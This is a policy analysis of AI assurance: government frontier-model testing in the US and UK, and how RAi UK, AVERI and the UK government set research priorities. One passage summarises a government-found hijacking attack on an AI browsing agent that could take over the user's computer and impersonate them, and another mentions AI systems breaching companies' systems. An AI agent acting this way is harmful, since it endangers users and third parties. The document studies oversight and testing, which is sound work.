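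The association has formed an official partnership with RAi UK. They marked it with a workshop in London on 8 April 2025, attended by researchers, policymakers and business leaders from Europe, Canada and the UK. In the introduction to their joint white paper, the partners say they want to put research into practice, speed up adoption and help organisations comply with regulation, but they do not assign anyone the job of maintaining the audit method or testing the tools on new problems.

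The white paper calls it "a significant challenge" to move the approaches of Confiance.ai, and of similar British and German programmes, into large-scale industrial practice. Many small firms can't afford audits, and many AI professionals regard governance as an unwelcome burden. As with certificates, finding out whether the tools made any car or aircraft safer would require comparing failure rates before and after their use.

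### Government agreements to test frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. As government testers, they can draw on classified information about cyberattacks and weapons that a private firm could not legally obtain.

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.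 Evaluators from other government agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

The developers get expert testing and a single point of contact in government. The government learns what the models can do and how American AI compares with its rivals. NIST also hopes for "voluntary product improvements", which means developers can ignore CAISI's findings.

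The clearest evidence that testing has changed a product comes from 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to fixes. Anthropic reported that one attack found by the government testers led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

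The companies wrote these accounts and could choose which cases to include. Still, the accounts describe specific faults that the developers' own staff had missed, and how the developers responded. To judge the whole programme, outsiders would need to know how many findings the companies did not act on. A yearly count of findings and fixes would be enough, and the companies could publish it without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

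American government testing has become more secretive. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the administration had told the testing body to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. The same month, the president signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order provides for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers who take part may have to give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to their first trusted partners.

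Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, but because they depend on government funding, they would be better placed to correct a technical error than to resist political pressure.

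The US administration finalised its voluntary hacking tests for AI models in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would report results. The testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

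CAISI's position has also weakened. It had a newly appointed director in May, but by November the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

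### Who speaks for whom

Assessors and developers have separate bodies to coordinate their work. The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the open letter on embedded evaluators, represents assessors, who gain from wider access, freedom to publish and more demand for their services. The Frontier Model Forum represents leading developers, who want credible assessments but also to protect their secrets and release dates. It advises giving assessors the minimum information they need, whereas the request in the open letter is for the same access as senior staff.

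Partnership on AI has a broader membership. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, and it now includes charities, universities and media organisations. RAi UK's *Responsible AI UK forms global partnership with ‘Partnership on AI’* calls it a "global multistakeholder initiative". People such as the county's claimants are more likely to be represented here than in a trade body, but membership may not give a charity much influence. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitude.

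A county deciding how much access to demand from its vendor should therefore compare the assessors' and developers' recommendations. Where the two agree, as they do on protecting personal data, the vendor will find it hard to object.

### Skilled testers without a model to test

Partnerships build capacity in a field that is short of skills. Singapore's testers worked on live products from ten industries, and AISI helped to create the free testing tool Inspect. RAi UK cites a British government count from November 2024 of 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists, but the government thought that many potential customers did not understand the risks of AI, the rules or the value of assurance. Published case studies may improve that understanding more than training another group of testers would.

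Testing capacity is of little use without access to models, as events in September 2026 showed. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official explained that this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

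AISI had money, experienced staff and its own tools, but developers gave it access voluntarily and it could not compel them to. By 11 October, the US administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had therefore depended on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the developers.

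This kind of dependence could also affect what a tester writes. An institute that expects to lose access to the next model if its report is harsh is in much the same position as an auditor who fears losing a fee. The September dispute showed every voluntary tester how quickly access can end. It is not evidence that AISI has ever softened a report, since the White House's stated reason was that it wanted to test the models first.

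A law can remove part of the risk. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation, appoint independent experts to carry it out and fine a provider that refuses. But a reluctant developer may supply only what the law requires and argue over the rest, whereas CAISI's partners have volunteered models with their safeguards removed. Britain could keep its voluntary agreements and also pass a law guaranteeing AISI basic access to any frontier model sold in the country. AISI could then still test models if a developer or the White House changed its mind again, although it might have to wait until they were on sale.

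## How research institutes set priorities

Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to models again, so it has to decide what else its testers should work on. Other bodies that fund or study AI assurance face similar choices, because the field doesn't have enough money or skilled people to work on all its open problems. To set priorities, Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) mostly consults people in the field. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes the audits it wants to exist and works out what is missing. The UK government studied what was holding back the market for assurance services.

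### Consultation: Responsible AI UK

RAi UK is a £31 million programme funded by UK Research and Innovation, a public body. To choose its research topics, it held more than 20 roundtables with academics, companies, charities and government across the four UK nations. According to RAi UK's *RAi Annual Report 2023 24* (2024), three themes emerged, including how to address the harms of AI and how organisations and economies can use it responsibly.

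RAi UK then ran a competition for large "keystone" grants of £2 million to £3.5 million per project (*Keystone Projects*, 2023). The first notice appeared on 1 November 2023, the full call followed on 30 November, and teams had to express interest by 15 December. UKRI was particularly interested in teams that would design their research with industry and the public. Six weeks is little time to find a charity or company willing to do that, so the timetable probably favoured teams that already had partners.

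In May 2024, UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* announced the winners. Three projects covered health and social care, law enforcement and financial services, and two dealt with productivity and the public's voice in AI. One winner, described in the University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to UK projects*, is a £3.5 million project on "participatory harm auditing" led by the computer scientist Simone Stumpf.

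Another keystone project, AdSoLve, studies how to test large language models in real-world settings. It uses examples from law and medicine to work out what a good benchmark needs. Better benchmarks would also help anyone auditing the county's chatbot.

On 10 April 2025, RAi UK and its French partner Confiance.ai held the online workshop on toolkits. The organisers wanted to know why so few organisations use them, whether anyone had asked for them, and what kinds of organisation the field lacks. After five presentations, people from government, public services, industry and research projects discussed these questions in groups. The resulting white paper from RAi UK identified several gaps:

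- Evidence of use: researchers have rarely studied organisations that use toolkits. Participants wanted better monitoring and case studies that show better outcomes.
- User feedback: toolkit makers seldom explain what they do with users' comments. Bodies that set standards for a profession or sector could help to collect feedback.
- Missing oversight bodies: nobody clearly has the job of training the trainers or auditing the auditors. The field also lacks an equivalent of Yellow Card, the British scheme for reporting problems with medicines and medical devices already in use.
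- Automated assurance: AI might replace both toolkits and specialists. RAi UK asks what people would lose if assurance became invisible, and suggests that using AI to navigate existing rules may differ in important ways from using it to write them.

RAi UK presents AdSoLve as a partial answer to the third gap, because an oversight body would need agreed ways to measure performance. But AdSoLve was awarded its funding a year before the workshop, so the workshop can at most have confirmed that priority. RAi UK had already deployed more than £15 million by the end of 2024.

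The next grants were much smaller. In January, RAi UK (2026) announced 11 projects that shared almost £200,000, or about £18,000 each. Their four priorities were sustainability, the costs and benefits of deploying AI, skills, and engineering, which RAi UK linked to the government's AI mission. Research on costs and benefits could help with the shortage of evidence, but £18,000 would not pay for the long randomised study that Kim and colleagues think toolkits need.

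Consultation also has trouble reaching the people who could best explain why toolkits fail. A manager who has never heard of toolkits, or who tried one and gave up, is unlikely to spend a day at a workshop about them. RAi UK could learn more by phoning a random sample of small firms and asking what they do instead of using toolkits.

### Working back from a goal: AVERI

A group of more than 40 authors led by AVERI's Miles Brundage began by describing what a good audit of a frontier AI company would look like. They drew on other industries and current AI assessments to set out eight principles. For example, auditors should have deep but secure access and be free to choose their own metrics instead of accepting the company's.

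They then asked what prevents such audits today, identified four obstacles and proposed two next steps for each.

| Obstacle | Next steps | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Audits could become a box-ticking exercise | Fund public analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are | AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers |
| | Create an "auditor of auditors" | Policymakers |
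| There are too few good auditors | Accredit auditors at several levels, with endorsements for specialties | Organisations that evaluate AI |
| | Protect good-faith researchers with safe harbours | Policymakers and developers |
| Companies have weak reasons to accept audits | Settle whether insurance covers AI risks | National governments |
| | Require audits when public bodies buy frontier AI | Policymakers |
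| The two highest AI Assurance Levels are not yet feasible | Fund research that makes AI companies easier to audit | Philanthropists, governments and frontier companies |
| | Try out the most demanding audits | Leading companies, with auditors, researchers and governments |

The last row shows how the method works. The highest assurance level would require auditors to rule out a secret training run, which they cannot yet do, so researchers need to develop the tools and companies need to let them practise.

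The step on insurance rests on a similar argument. An insurer whose policies exclude harm from AI has no reason to care whether a client's models are safe. An insurer that covers such harm has to estimate the risk before setting a price, and an audit would help. Insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer quickly and to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover.

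Each step names who should act, so outsiders can check progress. By December 2026, California had passed a law to register AI auditors, which is weaker than accrediting them. Evaluators had gained deeper access to Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody had published an audit close to the two highest assurance levels.

The main weakness of this method is that it takes the goal for granted. If thorough audits prevented little harm, much of the work on the eight steps would be wasted, and the steps might not reveal the problem. Even the proposed analysis of audit quality could find that auditors were careful and honest without showing that anyone was safer. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution partly because a regulator punished the worst plants. An agenda for AI audits therefore also needs research on what companies and regulators do with the findings.

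Many of the authors would benefit if governments followed their advice. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, and of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells certification and insurance. No author lists a frontier developer as an affiliation. That helps keep the proposals independent of the companies under audit, but developers, who would have to give auditors access, might have spotted practical problems. Brundage and colleagues note that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

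### Market analysis: the UK government's roadmap

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), DSIT, the UK government's technology department, began with an estimate that the UK's AI assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and provided 12,500 jobs. It projected that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcame barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

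The projection is very uncertain. When the government launched a new assurance consortium in June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) repeated the figure of nearly £19 billion. But in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, techUK's Sue Daley said the market could grow six-fold over the next decade, which would make it worth about £6 billion.

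DSIT next examined what was holding back third-party assurance firms, which make up a fairly small part of the market. It held roundtables with industry, regulators, standards and accreditation bodies, and assurance firms. It also commissioned research on the EU's AI Act and worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, on the skills auditors need. DSIT identified four barriers and chose a response to each.

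| Barrier | What DSIT found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Customers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad | Build a recognised profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics |
| Skills | Auditors need technical, legal and social knowledge, but have no clear route into the job | Write a framework of skills and competencies |
| Information access | Clients fear revealing secrets and may not know what an assessor needs | Map what each type of assurance requires, then write guidelines |
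| Innovation | Firms have weak commercial reasons to invest in new methods | Set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund |

DSIT considered two other ways to improve quality. One was for a certifier to approve a firm's method, such as its procedure for a bias audit. But certification can be slow and expensive, and DSIT worried that it would suggest experts agreed on methods when they did not. The other was for the accreditation body UKAS to assess the firms themselves, but there were too few standards to assess them against. DSIT therefore chose to develop a profession, though it acknowledged that creating a regulated one immediately could be premature.

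This choice suited BCS, the chartered institute for people who work in IT. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and it said the roadmap reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. It now leads the consortium designing the profession. BCS has relevant experience, but it would also probably gain members and influence if registration became normal. A register of individuals also leaves the auditee free to choose and pay the auditor's firm, so a qualified auditor can still have an incentive to write a false report, as certified auditors in Gujarat did.

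### What the roadmap had delivered by late 2026

The consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for a one-year term. Its core members include UKAS, the standards body BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. techUK leads a separate advisory group for industry. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year: the code of ethics and a registration process, the skills framework, the requirements for information access, and recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession.

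Most of the innovation money appears to have gone to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national centre for measurement science. DSIT had promised to open the fund for applications in spring 2026, but in January it signed a four-year contract with NPL to run a new Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL calls a "cornerstone" of the fund. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists the value as £10.5 million before tax. If all of that comes from the £11 million fund, only about £500,000 remains for other organisations.

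DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative. NPL does have rare expertise in estimating measurement uncertainty, which many AI tests ignore. Smaller firms may still get help, because the contract requires the centre to support companies that develop assurance products. But a July entry in the OECD's policy database, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed no application round or awards. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November, still referred to "future funding and support opportunities".

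The centre is also using consultation to set its priorities. NPL asked assurance firms, developers, buyers, researchers and regulators what they could not currently test, to help it decide which problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Crick points out that the form had no category for the creative industries, media, sport or culture, so people in those fields had to choose "Other".

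The call for evidence closed on 9 October, a month before the launch. By then, the contract had set the broad programme of measurement research, industry support and knowledge sharing. Respondents could influence which tests NPL worked on, but probably not the decision to spend the money on measurement.

The centre's published targets include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet these without making any test more accurate. A more useful target would be for two laboratories to test the same chatbot independently and get results that agree within their stated uncertainty.

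### How each method would treat the same problem

The three methods draw on different people and evidence, so each tends to miss different problems.

| | RAi UK | AVERI and co-authors | UK roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is heard | People who attend roundtables and workshops | Assessors, academics and policy specialists | Industry, regulators, standards bodies and assurance firms |
| Main evidence | Participants' experience and project reports | Other industries and current AI assessments | Economic estimates, roundtables and commissioned research |
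| Measure of success | Practical impact, without a standard way to track it | Whether more rigorous audits become possible | A larger market, wider use of AI and numbers of outputs |
| Who or what it may miss | Organisations that ignore toolkits | Everyday products outside frontier companies | Harms that no customer will pay to investigate |

All of these ways of setting priorities could miss the county chatbot's poor Spanish answers. A consultation would probably identify the problem only if a claimants' adviser took part. AVERI's agenda covers the company that built the underlying model, but the fault might be in the search tool the county attached to it. A market analysis would include the problem if the county were willing to pay for a test in Spanish, but the claimants who need the test have no budget for it.

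None of the methods gives much attention to whether an organisation should build a system at all. RAi UK notes that toolkits rarely cover this question and usually concentrate on how to deliver an AI system. The government's omission is easy to explain, because DSIT supports assurance largely to increase the use of AI. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to give people enough confidence to adopt frontier AI widely. Research that led to fewer AI systems would be a failure by DSIT's standard and would do little to achieve the wide adoption that Brundage and colleagues want.

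Elected councillors need evidence to decide whether the county should have a chatbot at all, so research institutes can inform that decision as well as test the chatbot. An institute could pay for a trial in which some claimants use the chatbot and others speak to an extra caseworker hired for the same money, then compare how many in each group receive the right payment. If the caseworker did better, the county would have a good reason to abandon the chatbot, even if the chatbot had passed its audit.

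### A narrower job for the AI Security Institute

A government can also change an institute's priorities directly. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

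Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope. Kyle's reply is partly persuasive, because AISI had already concentrated on extreme risks, and a small team does better work on a few problems. But other public support for research on bias was ending too. DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had given four teams more than £500,000 in total to develop ways to audit for bias, finished the following month. The later £11 million fund concentrates on highly capable AI. Some work continues elsewhere, including at NPL, which tests how well police facial recognition works for different groups of people.

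AISI's critics now also question whether it can keep doing its narrower job. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective but argue that it can no longer count on seeing models before release, even though developers restored its access after a 17-day gap in the autumn.

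Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British assurance firms grow by turning its Inspect software into an industry standard and helping public bodies decide what to require from assessors. They also suggest that it study ways to verify claims about AI and to trace what AI agents do. They acknowledge that supporting the wider assurance industry would need a political decision to expand AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

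Helping public buyers would be useful even if AISI never regained reliable early access, because the institute can test products already on sale. This work could also bring it back to some questions about fairness. If a British council asked what to check before buying a benefits chatbot, AISI should put accuracy in every language the council's claimants speak near the top of the list.
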